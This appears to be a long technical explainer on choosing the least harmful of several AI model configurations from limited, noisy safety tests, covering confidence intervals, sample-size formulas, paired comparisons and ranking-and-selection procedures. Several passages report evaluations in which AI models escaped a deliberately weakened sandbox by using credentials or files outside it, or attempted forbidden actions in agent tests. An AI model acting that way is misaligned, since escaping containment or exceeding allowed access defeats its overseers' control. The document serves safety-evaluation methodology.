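# Choosing the Safest of Several AI Model Configurations from Few, Noisy Evaluations

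## Choosing the safest configuration: the problem and its terms

Choosing the safest of several AI configurations is a problem in applied statistics. A developer has several versions of one system, can pay for a limited number of tests, and must deploy the version that produces harmful output least often. For example, a team might have eight versions of a customer assistant: two language models, each with two system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message), each with and without an output filter. The team can pay for 4,000 test runs in total. Each run ends in a verdict of harmful or harmless, and each verdict depends partly on chance.

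Statisticians have worked on problems like this since the 1950s. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) recount in *Review on Ranking and Selection* that once researchers had shown that several grains differed in yield, or several drugs in effect, they naturally asked which one was best. This question gave rise to the field called ranking and selection. Machine-learning researchers came to the same question through the theory of slot machines, or "bandits", and call it best-arm identification. They call each option an arm and each test of an option a pull.

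A *configuration* is one complete version of the system that the team could deploy, including its model, system prompt, filters and sampling settings. In *StepCOPS*, a procedure for picking one of 24 configurations, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) include the model's saved state, the system prompt, the chat template, the rules for generating text and for stopping, the program that parses the output, and the fallback behaviour. Changing any of these creates a new configuration with its own unknown safety record.

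In a *run*, a configuration answers one prompt or does one task, and a *judge* labels the result harmful or harmless. The judge may be a language model, a trained classifier or a person. A *human audit* is an expert's check of a run that an automatic judge has already scored. The *harm rate* of a configuration is the probability that a run is harmful, for a stated set of prompts and a stated scoring rule, since changing either can change the rate. In *SafeTune* (2026), a study of how to make small models less harmful by tuning their settings and prompts, four untuned models gave harmful answers at rates from 2.9 to 46.7 percent, but every test prompt was an attempt to elicit harm. The same models would presumably have far lower harm rates on ordinary customer questions.

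The usual mathematical model of a run is a Bernoulli trial, a toss of a biased coin. The outcome is 1 (harmful) with probability p, the harm rate, and 0 (harmless) with probability 1 − p. If n runs produce h harmful outputs, the natural estimate of p is h/n, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). A configuration with a true harm rate of 2 percent produces ten harmful outputs in 500 runs on average, and counts from about 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

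### What runs cost

The simplest way to deal with noise is to run more evaluations, and for short questions with short answers that may be the right choice. It becomes more expensive when the system under test is an agent that takes dozens of steps per task and calls a model at each one. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026), which saves runs by predicting some of the scores, cites costs of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and roughly $40,000 for a comparison of 9 models across 9 benchmarks.

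The GAIA figure comes from Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, and is a maximum, before any discount for cached text. GAIA has 165 tasks, so the most expensive agent cost $17.14 per task; the median was $0.85. The 21,730 runs that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each. As Tolochinsky and colleagues point out, these are single-run figures, and an agent whose behavior varies between attempts needs several attempts per task.

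*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over GAIA cost $122 to $1,305 across three frontier models in June 2026, and up to $2,270 on a benchmark of software tasks involving images. A team pays this again after each change to a prompt or a model, perhaps dozens of times in one development cycle.

Safety tests fall in the same price range. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, a batch of 50 runs of one coding task cost $40.76 on average, or 82 cents a run. At that price, the team's 4,000 runs would cost about $3,260; at $17.14 each, they would cost $68,560. One set of results in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about $160,000 in model calls, including an estimated $9,000 to $17,000 for judges to reread the transcripts.

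Judging adds a cost that depends heavily on who does it. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.01 for an automatic judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. At those prices, judging 4,000 runs costs $40 with the automatic judge and $800 with human reviewers. Twenty cents covers only a quick look at a support ticket, so having an expert read a fifty-step agent transcript would cost much more.

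### Estimating, comparing, choosing

Teams often confuse three goals that need different amounts of data. One is to *estimate* a single configuration's harm rate, for instance to publish it or check it against a limit. Another is to *test* whether two configurations differ, while controlling the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. The team with eight assistants needs to *choose* the best of several, which does not require an accurate harm rate for the winner or a ranking of the others.

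Choosing the safest configuration can therefore need much less data than estimating each harm rate accurately. Suppose one configuration has a harm rate of 1 percent and another 10 percent, and each gets 100 runs. The estimate for the worse one has a large standard error, 3 percentage points, but the chance that it shows fewer harms than the better one is only about one in a thousand. With 400 runs each, the standard error halves to 1.5 points, while the chance of choosing wrongly falls below one in a hundred million. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, explain that the probability of a false selection falls exponentially with the number of samples, while the error of an estimate shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of that number. They credit the observation to simulation researchers of the early 1990s.

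The exponential rate depends on how far apart the options are, and it is slow between harm rates of 1 and 2 percent. The possible range of outcomes also matters. Glynn and Juneja prove that if outcomes have no upper bound and are not otherwise restricted, no procedure can guarantee a small error probability with a finite expected number of samples, because a rare enormous value could always overturn the ranking. This result would apply to a severity score with no upper limit, but it does not apply to harm rates, which are based on yes-or-no labels.

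Ndzomga found a similar asymmetry in practice when using a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the whole. Across eight agent benchmarks, the predicted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.90 to 0.96. The predicted scores did worse, and the share of variation they explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under the least favourable way of splitting the agents. These figures do not carry over directly to harm rates, which are mostly near zero, because they come from task success rates, which are mostly in the middle of the scale.

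The problem also differs from the standard bandit problem, in which every pull yields a reward and the player wants the largest total while still learning which arm is best. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall compared with always pulling the best arm. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains when this is the wrong measure. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because every inferior treatment harms a patient. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a cream has a separate test phase, so only the formula it finally sells matters.

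A team that tests in a sandbox is in the cosmetics firm's position, because a harmful output there does no more damage than a harmless one. A team that experiments on live users is in the clinic's position. The two situations call for different procedures. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger the error it must risk in its final recommendation, because it samples the arms that look worse too rarely to be sure about them. They also find that such strategies can still beat dividing the pulls equally among the arms when the number of pulls is small or moderate.

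### Measures of success and two designs

The *gap* of a configuration is its harm rate minus the lowest harm rate among the candidates. Most of the literature looks for the option with the largest mean, while the safest configuration is the one with the smallest mean harm. Counting harmless runs instead of harmful ones turns one problem into the other.

A procedure's *probability of correct selection* is the chance that it chooses the configuration with the lowest true harm rate. This measure treats all mistakes alike. *Simple regret* is the gap of the configuration the team deploys, meaning how much higher its true harm rate is than the lowest one available. Ranking-and-selection authors call its average the expected opportunity cost. Simple regret is often more informative for safety because it measures the size of a mistake. Over a million conversations like those in the test, a regret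 of one percentage point means 10,000 additional harmful outputs, and nine points means 90,000.

Two configurations may be so close that no practical test can separate them. In 1954, Robert Bechhofer addressed this problem with the *indifference zone*, whose width, δ, is the smallest gap the evaluator cares about. The evaluator accepts mistakes among configurations closer than this. In its classic form, the procedure only guarantees choosing the best configuration with probability at least 1 − α when the best leads every other by at least δ. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from a guarantee on the probability of good selection, the chance that the chosen configuration lies within δ of the best. The second guarantee is stronger because it holds whatever the true rates are.

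Any procedure needs rules for which configuration to run next, when to stop, and which configuration to recommend. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) define a strategy by these three rules in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* and distinguish two designs. Under a *fixed budget*, the evaluator sets the number of runs beforehand and tries to minimise the chance of a wrong choice. Under *fixed confidence* (called "fixed precision" in ranking and selection), the evaluator sets the tolerated chance of a wrong choice beforehand and tries to minimise the number of runs, which depends on the results. The team with 4,000 runs has a fixed budget. A team whose policy requires 95 percent certainty before launch has a fixed confidence and may not know how many runs it needs until testing ends.

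Chick, Li and Hong (2026) argue in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* that this pair leaves out a third design, which minimises the sum of the sampling cost and the expected cost of choosing badly instead of fixing either quantity. They ask why the tolerated error should be the same whether an observation costs a hundredth of a cent or $100,000. The question is fair for AI evaluation, where both costs are imaginable. To use their design, the team must express a harmful output and a test run in the same unit.

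### The eight-configuration example

The team's configurations, A to H, are ordered from safest to least safe. Their true harm rates, which the team does not know, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 percent. In the rare version of the example, every rate is one-tenth as high and the budget is still 4,000 runs. The simplest plan splits the budget equally, with 500 runs for each configuration. A *clean sheet* is a test in which a configuration produces no harmful output.

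| Configuration | Harm rate | Gap (points) | Expected harmful outputs in 500 runs | Harm rate, rare version | Expected harmful outputs in 500 runs, rare version | Chance of a clean sheet, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| B | 2% | 1 | 10 | 0.2% | 1 | 37% |
| C | 3% | 2 | 15 | 0.3% | 1.5 | 22% |
| D | 4% | 3 | 20 | 0.4% | 2 | 13% |
| E | 5% | 4 | 25 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
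| F | 6% | 5 | 30 | 0.6% | 3 | 5% |
| G | 8% | 7 | 40 | 0.8% | 4 | 2% |
| H | 10% | 9 | 50 | 1.0% | 5 | 0.7% |

If the team deploys whichever configuration has the fewest harmful outputs and breaks ties at random, it picks A about 90 percent of the time. When it picks wrong, it nearly always picks B, so the average simple regret is small, a little over a tenth of a percentage point. An evaluator with an indifference zone of 1.5 points would not count choosing B as a mistake. The plan still wastes runs, because H gets as many as A or B, the only two that are hard to tell apart.

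In the rare version, the same plan finds A only about 44 percent of the time. A shows no failures in six tests out of ten, and in nearly two out of three, at least one of the seven worse configurations also shows none.

### What the methods take for granted

Selection procedures allocate runs differently, but nearly all of them make the same three assumptions about what a run is.

Runs must be independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the chance element in another. This fails if, say, the 4,000 prompts are paraphrases of forty originals. A team may deliberately give up independence between configurations by using a *paired comparison*, in which it runs the configurations on the same prompts and compares them prompt by prompt, so that they all face the same hard prompts. Shihab and colleagues assume that results are independent from prompt to prompt but allow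 any dependence among the 24 configurations within a prompt.

We assume that each configuration has one fixed harm rate throughout testing, and that this is the rate that matters to the team. But Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged address without notice, and that services reselling access can by default serve differently compressed copies of a model under one name. A measured rate may also reflect the test more than the configuration, if the configuration behaves differently when the set-up changes.

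The setup assumes that the judge is faithful, meaning that its labels match what the team means by harm, or at least that its errors affect all configurations equally. Suppose the judge misses four in five of D's harmful outputs because D phrases them politely, and makes no other errors. D's true rate of 4 percent then appears as 0.8 percent, below A's 1 percent, and a larger budget only makes the team more likely to choose D. Ao and colleagues prove that when a judge's bias varies by configuration, no number of automatic scores can guarantee the right choice. Shihab and colleagues accordingly limit their guarantee to the score that their fixed panel of judges gives, and make no claim about harm to people.

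## How many runs it takes to tell two harm rates apart

Even if the three assumptions hold (runs are independent, harm rates stay fixed and the judge labels faithfully), the team still has only counts. If A gives 5 harmful outputs in 500 runs and B gives 10, the team must estimate the underlying harm rates from those counts. The team can do this with textbook statistics, but telling low harm rates apart takes many runs.

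### The uncertainty in one observed rate

The variance of an observed rate is the square of its standard error, p(1 − p)/n. When p is small, this is close to p/n, so a low harm rate has a small absolute error but a large relative one. After 500 runs, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points for A, whose rate is 1 percent, and 1.3 points for H, whose rate is 10 percent.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that, over many repetitions of a test, contains the true rate 95 percent of the time. The simplest version is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works well when the rate is near 50 percent but badly when it is near zero. With one harmful output in 500 runs, the lower end is negative. With none, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though 500 runs without harm don't prove that the configuration never fails.

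Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. The simple version uses the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson asked of each candidate rate p whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself would produce, and kept every p that passes. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

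In 1934, Clopper and Pearson introduced an interval that doesn't use the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would have the same chance. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time whatever that rate is, and usually more often, so it tends to be a little wide. Wilson's interval comes closer to 95 percent on average but falls below it at some rates.

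| Harmful outputs in 500 runs | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 0.76% | 0 to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.19 to 0.59% | 0.04 to 1.12% | 0.01 to 1.11% |
| 5 | 0.13 to 1.87% | 0.43 to 2.32% | 0.33 to 2.32% |
| 10 | 0.77 to 3.23% | 1.09 to 3.64% | 0.96 to 3.65% |

At these sample sizes, either of the two better intervals is adequate. The last two rows correspond to typical results for A and B, and their intervals overlap widely. But overlap is a poor test of whether the rates differ, because it compares the worst case for one rate with the worst case for the other, and both are unlikely to occur at once. The proper calculation uses the difference between the rates directly.

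### The sample-size formula

If the two configurations run independently, the variance of the difference between their observed rates is the sum of the two variances. Evaluators conventionally declare a difference when it exceeds 1.96 of its own standard errors, which holds the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 percent. *Power* is the chance of declaring a difference when there is one. For 80 percent power the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of runs for each configuration:

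n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For harm rates of 1 and 2 percent, the variances are 0.0099 and 0.0196, which add to 0.0295. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.0001, gives 295, and multiplying that by 7.85 (the square of 2.80) gives 2,316 runs for each configuration. The two configurations together would need 4,632 runs, more than the team's whole budget for all eight. Raising the power to 90 percent would require about 3,100 runs each.

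The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two harm rates, so the number of runs needed falls quickly as the gap grows. The table gives the runs per configuration needed to distinguish A from each of the others at 80 percent power.

| A compared with | Runs each | Runs each, rare version |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2,316 | 23,508 |
| C | 766 | 7,830 |
| D | 422 | 4,346 |
| E | 282 | 2,931 |
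| F | 209 | 2,187 |
| G | 134 | 1,432 |
| H | 97 | 1,057 |

Dividing both harm rates by ten means the team needs about ten times as many runs, because the variance falls tenfold and the squared gap a hundredfold. With 500 runs per configuration, the team has at least 80 percent power to tell A from D or anything worse. In the rare version, 500 runs don't give it that power for any pair that includes A. The smallest run counts are somewhat too low, because the formula uses a normal approximation, which is less accurate when harmful outputs are few, and A would produce only about one in 97 runs.

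At 500 runs each, the test detects the difference between A and B only about one time in four, but A shows the lower observed rate about 90 percent of the time. Picking the safer configuration takes less evidence than showing that the difference is statistically significant. If the team had only A and B to choose from and wanted a 95 percent chance of picking the better one, about 800 runs each would be enough, because the difference would then equal 1.645 standard errors. The 2,316 figure applies to a team that wants to state publicly that A is safer than B.

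### Differences that published tests could and could not detect

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping, and counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports rates of 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 5.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

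Mythos 5.2 has the lower measured harm rate of the first two models, but the difference is too small to show that it is safer. If each model met 1,800 independent scenarios once, the rates correspond to roughly 56 and 59 harmful outcomes, with Wilson intervals of 2.4 to 4.0 percent and 2.6 to 4.2 percent. By the sample-size formula, detecting a true difference of 0.2 points with 80 percent power would take about 120,000 runs per model. At 82 cents a run, as in the ORBIT batches, the comparison would cost around $200,000.

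The two models may still differ in safety on this test, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favour of Opus 5.5 to 1.3 points in favour of Mythos 5.2. A buyer can conclude that neither model is much worse than the other here, and should choose between them on other grounds.

The older models take far fewer runs to tell apart. For harm rates of 39 and 3.1 percent, the formula gives 17 runs per model. The approximation is rough with so few runs, and an exact calculation would give somewhat more, but a couple of dozen scenarios would have revealed most of the change between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The comparison of Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 falls between these extremes and needs 1,946 scenarios per model, close to the number Anthropic used.

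Public safety benchmarks are mostly smaller than Anthropic's test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) used 8,000 simulations per comparison to estimate the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent between two models. Power ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), two widely cited collections of harmful requests, had 22.6 and 18.7 percent power. A developer who halved the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and checked with AdvBench would fail to detect the improvement more than three times in four.

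By Kaur's count, a one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80 percent power. It looks only for an improvement, so it has a lower threshold than a two-sided test, 1.645 standard errors. This suits a developer checking whether a new version improves on the old one. The team with eight assistants does not know beforehand which of any two is safer, so it needs a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction and takes 4,670 prompts per model.

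These percentages describe designs at an assumed harm rate, and Kaur did not measure any model's rate. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check for excessive refusal, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Power is higher when harm is common, and at a starting rate of 8 percent, half of the eight suites reach 80 percent power. Kaur also separates comparing two models from setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Setting a limit is easier, so a suite too small to compare two models may be big enough for that.

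An evaluator can also fix the number of runs and solve the formula for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference that the test would find with 80 percent power. If A's harm rate is 1 percent, 500 runs of each configuration can reliably distinguish A only from a configuration with a harm rate of about 3.7 percent or more. A null result is very hard to interpret without the minimum detectable effect. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports it for tests of six models working as agents with access to sensitive records. One question was whether a system that blocks forbidden actions also makes the models attempt them less often. No model's rate changed by more than 4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With about 252 runs per group, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points. The paper therefore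 concludes that it found no deterrent effect at this sample size, and leaves open that a smaller one exists.

### Running the same prompt more than once

Repeating old test prompts is easier than writing new ones. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same configuration can answer a prompt harmlessly nine times and harmfully the tenth. Repeats therefore give some information about the harm rate, but less than the same number of runs on new prompts.

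To see how much less, we can give each prompt its own harm probability, the share of a configuration's answers to that prompt that would be harmful. The harm rate p is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. The total variance of a single run on a random prompt, p(1 − p), splits into two parts. The *between-prompt* variance comes from differences in harm probability between prompts, and the *within-prompt* variance comes from randomness in the configuration's answers to the same prompt. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total. If ρ is 0, all prompts have the same harm probability, and a repeat gives as much information as a new prompt. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always produces harm or never does, and a repeat adds no information.

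With N prompts and m runs of each, averaging over the repeats divides the within-prompt variance by Nm, but divides the between-prompt variance only by N. Adding the two parts and simplifying gives

variance of the observed rate = p(1 − p)/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. If the team runs 50 prompts ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 91 independent runs. Further repeats hardly help, because with 50 prompts and this ρ the effective sample size can never exceed 100.

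ρ can easily reach 0.5 when only a few prompts cause harm. Suppose one prompt in fifty makes A produce harmful output half the time and the rest never do. A's harm rate is then 1 percent and ρ is very nearly 0.5. If 50 random prompts are run ten times each, there is a 36 percent chance that the set contains no harmful prompt, in which case all 500 runs are harmless. With 500 different prompts, run once each, the chance of no harmful output is under 1 percent.

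Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 illustrates the same difficulty. Kaur cites its statement that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could represent anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. The rate per response matters for deployment because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. In one of the flagged cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad, much as in the example of A's weak prompts.

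Cartagena and Teixeira faced the problem on a larger scale. They ran every combination of scenario and settings three times and used a test that treats all runs as independent, which they acknowledge understates the standard errors. As a check, they kept one randomly chosen run of each combination, which cut the sample from about 252 to about 84 per group, and repeated the analysis with 100 random selections. Of the 16 differences that had been significant, 13 remained so, and the three that dropped out were the smallest. This check is sensible for effects as large as theirs, which were 21 to 57 points between the best and worst system prompt for a given model. For gaps of one or two points, discarding two thirds of the runs would lose too much information, and it is better to estimate ρ and adjust the standard errors.

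Clustering can arise without repeats, because benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that in families of 25 prompts, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4. Agent tests have the same structure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test that places more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 simulated sandboxes, about 65 in each. Anthropic's newest models misbehaved in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of the scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, 1,700 per model would be just enough to tell 0.6 from 1.6 percent at 80 percent power. If ρ within a sandbox were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 4.2, and the 1,700 scenarios would give only as much information as about 400 independent ones. If two models do badly in the same sandboxes, part of this loss cancels when they are compared.

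A long-standing rule in survey statistics gives the most economical number of runs per prompt as √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where a new prompt costs c times as much as a run. If ρ is 0.5 and the expert time for a new prompt costs as much as nine runs, the rule gives three runs per prompt. If the team already has thousands of prompts, for instance from logs of past conversations, it should run each one once. But if it cares only about the prompts in the test, such as a fixed list of questions that the assistant must never answer, repeats are the only way to learn more. Between-prompt variance then adds no uncertainty, because the team isn't generalising to other prompts.

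This arithmetic is not new to statistics, but evaluators of language models were slow to adopt it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic advised evaluators to treat benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population, adjust standard errors for related questions, and compare models question by question. Researchers have since adopted much of this advice, but developers apply less of it in their public documents. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate, and none that reported how far its runs depended on one another.

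### Giving every configuration the same prompts

In an unpaired test, A or B may get more of the hard prompts by chance, which adds noise to the comparison. A paired comparison removes this noise.

Each prompt then has four possible outcomes: both answers are harmless, both are harmful, only A's is harmful, or only B's is. The first two say nothing about which configuration is safer. All the evidence lies in the *discordant* prompts, those on which exactly one configuration produces harm. If d is the share of prompts that are discordant, the number of prompts needed for 80 percent power is

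n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

When A and B fail independently of each other, d is 2.96 percent and the formula gives 2,316 prompts, the same as without pairing. At the other extreme, B fails on every prompt that A fails on. The discordant prompts are then only the 1 percent on which B alone fails, and the number needed falls by two thirds, to about 780. Since each prompt goes to both configurations, that is about 1,560 runs instead of 4,632.

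Real configurations will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Even if B can fail on every prompt where A can, random variation in their answers means they won't always fail on the same prompts in a given test. Suppose 2 percent of prompts break A half the time, and those prompts plus another 2 percent break B half the time. The harm rates are still 1 and 2 percent, but B also fails on only half of the prompts where A fails in a given test, and the comparison takes about 1,560 prompts.

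Even with pairing, Anthropic used too few scenarios to reliably tell the harm rates of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 apart. Pairing helps most if Opus 5.5 broke the rules in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did. Opus 5.5 alone would then break them in 0.2 percent of scenarios, and Anthropic would still need about 3,900 scenarios, more than twice as many as it used.

The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, published in 1947. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first configuration is harmful and c the number on which only the second is. If the two harm rates are equal, each of these b + c prompts is equally likely to count toward b or c. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

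When there are few discordant prompts, evaluators should use exact coin-toss probabilities instead. Suppose B fails on five prompts that A passes, and A fails on none that B passes. The statistic is 25/5 = 5, which is over the threshold. But the chance that five fair tosses all land the same way is 1 in 16, or 6.25 percent, so the exact test does not reach significance. With six such prompts, the probability falls to about 3 percent and the result is significant. A low harm rate leaves few discordant prompts even in a large test, so the difference between the two versions of the test matters for safety work.

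Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used McNemar's test to compare ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model. Each guardrail classified the same 1,445 prompts, 935 that should be blocked and 510 that should be let through. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3 percent correctly (interval 83.4 to 87.1), and the runner-up, WildGuard-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, classified 82.8 percent correctly (interval 80.8 to 84.8). The intervals overlap, and an unpaired test gives a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the two were equally accurate) of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001 for Qwen3Guard-8B against WildGuard-7B and against each of the other eight guardrails.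 All nine differences remained significant after Young's correction for making 45 comparisons.

The two scores differ by about 36 prompts. For McNemar's test to give a p-value of 0.001 with that difference, the two guardrails can have disagreed in correctness on at most about 120 prompts. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on nearly 390. The weaker guardrail must therefore also have misclassified most of the prompts that the better one got wrong. Errors overlapped across the whole group too, as 291 prompts were misclassified by at least seven of the ten guardrails, compared with the roughly 40 expected from independent errors at the same rates.

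A significant paired result still applies only to prompts like those in the test. Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0 percent accurate on the prompts from public collections but 33.8 percent accurate on the 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, where several lower-ranked guardrails did better. McNemar's test had shown which guardrail was most accurate on a mixture in which nine-tenths of the prompts were public. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not have changed that ranking.

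The team with eight assistants can improve its plan, while keeping to the same 4,000 runs, by running the same 500 different prompts once on every configuration. If every prompt that draws a harmful output from A also draws one from B, B can never show fewer harmful outputs than A, and the two tie less than 1 percent of the time. The team would then prefer A to B in more than 99 of 100 such tests, compared with about 90 when each configuration has its own prompts. The benefit is smaller when the prompts that draw harmful outputs from A and B overlap less.

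## Ranking-and-selection procedures that fix the error rate in advance

The team has about a 90 percent chance of picking A with separate prompts and up to a 99 percent chance with shared ones, but calculating these figures requires the true harm rates, which the team does not know. Fixed-confidence ranking-and-selection procedures guarantee a minimum probability of correct selection without those rates. The evaluator first chooses this minimum, written P*, and an indifference zone, δ. These two choices determine the number of runs.

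### Bechhofer's rule and its version for yes-or-no results

Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, assumed that measurements follow a normal distribution with a known variance σ², the same for every option. His rule has three steps:

1. Set P* and δ.
2. Measure every option n = 2h²σ²/δ² times, rounding up.
3. Choose the option with the best average, which here means the lowest observed harm rate.

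The rule picks the best option with probability at least P* whenever the best leads the runner-up by δ or more.

The constant h comes from the hardest case the guarantee covers, in which every rival is exactly δ worse than the best option. With eight options, the best must then beat all seven rivals at once, and h is the value that the largest of the seven standardised errors stays below with probability P*. These errors are correlated because all seven comparisons use the best option's result. Statistical tables list h, which depends only on P* and the number of options. At 95 percent it is 1.645 for two options and about 2.34 for eight. Since the formula squares h, choosing among eight options takes about twice as many runs per option as choosing between two.

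The variance of a yes-or-no result depends on the unknown rate, so Sobel and Huyett's *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) gives sample sizes that work whatever the rates are. The experimenter chooses P* and a smallest difference d*, reads the number of tests per process from a table, and picks the process with the most successes. The tables cover 2, 3, 4 and 10 processes and differences from 5 to 50 percentage points, with graphs for values in between.

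A zone of one percentage point is far smaller than any in those tables, but Bechhofer's formula gives a close approximation if σ² is set to 0.25, the largest possible variance, which occurs at a rate of 50 percent. For eight configurations, a P* of 95 percent and a δ of one point, the formula requires about 27,400 runs per configuration, or 219,000 in all. At 82 cents a run, that would cost about $180,000.

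Harm rates of 1 or 2 percent have a variance near 0.02 or less. With σ² = 0.02, the formula requires about 2,190 runs per configuration and 17,500 in all, for about $14,400. Ignoring what the team already knows about its assistants would therefore cost 12.5 times as much. Sobel and Huyett offered an alternative specification for experimenters who have some prior knowledge of the success rates, as most safety teams do.

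The smaller figure of 2,190 runs per configuration is enough only if the best configuration's harm rate is no higher than about 1.5 percent. If the best had a rate of 5 percent and the others 6 percent, that many runs would identify it only a little over 70 percent of the time.

Even the smaller figure is more than the team needs, because most of A's rivals are much worse. With the true harm rates, 500 runs each would find A about nine times in ten, and about 830 would raise that to 95 percent. If B to H all had harm rates of 2 percent, 500 runs each would find A only about two times in three. Most of the difference between 830 and 2,190 comes from not knowing how far behind the rivals are.

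### Keeping a set instead of one winner

Shanti Gupta proposed a rule in 1956 that needs no indifference zone. The evaluator sets P*, runs every configuration n times, and keeps each one whose observed harm rate is within hσ√(2/n) of the lowest, with the same h as before. The kept configurations include the best one with probability at least P*, whatever the true rates are and however small n is. The evaluator can't control how many configurations remain.

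With 500 runs per configuration and a variance of 0.02, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, or about ten harmful outputs. If every configuration produces its expected count, the team keeps A, B and C. With the worst-case variance of 0.25, the margin grows to 37 harmful outputs, and the team can drop only H.

A team might want to choose from the remaining set on other grounds, such as cost or speed. *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005) shows that the same data and the same h also give confidence intervals for how far each option is from the best of the others. At the expected counts, A is at most 1.1 points worse than its best rival, but C could be up to 4.1 points worse. Being in the set is therefore weak evidence that C is nearly as safe as A.

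Gupta's rule is most useful as a first step. *Screening Simulated Systems for Optimization* (Zhao, Eckman and Gatica, 2023) describes screening as a powerful tool that uses few resources and has received less attention than selection.

### Estimating the variance first

Yosef Rinott's rule of 1978 removes the need to know the variance, and lets each option have its own. It works in two stages:

1. Set P*, δ and a first-stage size n₀.
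2. Run every configuration n₀ times and calculate the variance S² of its results.
3. Continue each configuration until it has h²S²/δ² runs in total, or stop at n₀ if that is larger. This h is a different constant, and its square is about 12 for eight options and a first stage of 500.
4. Choose the configuration with the lowest harm rate over all its runs.

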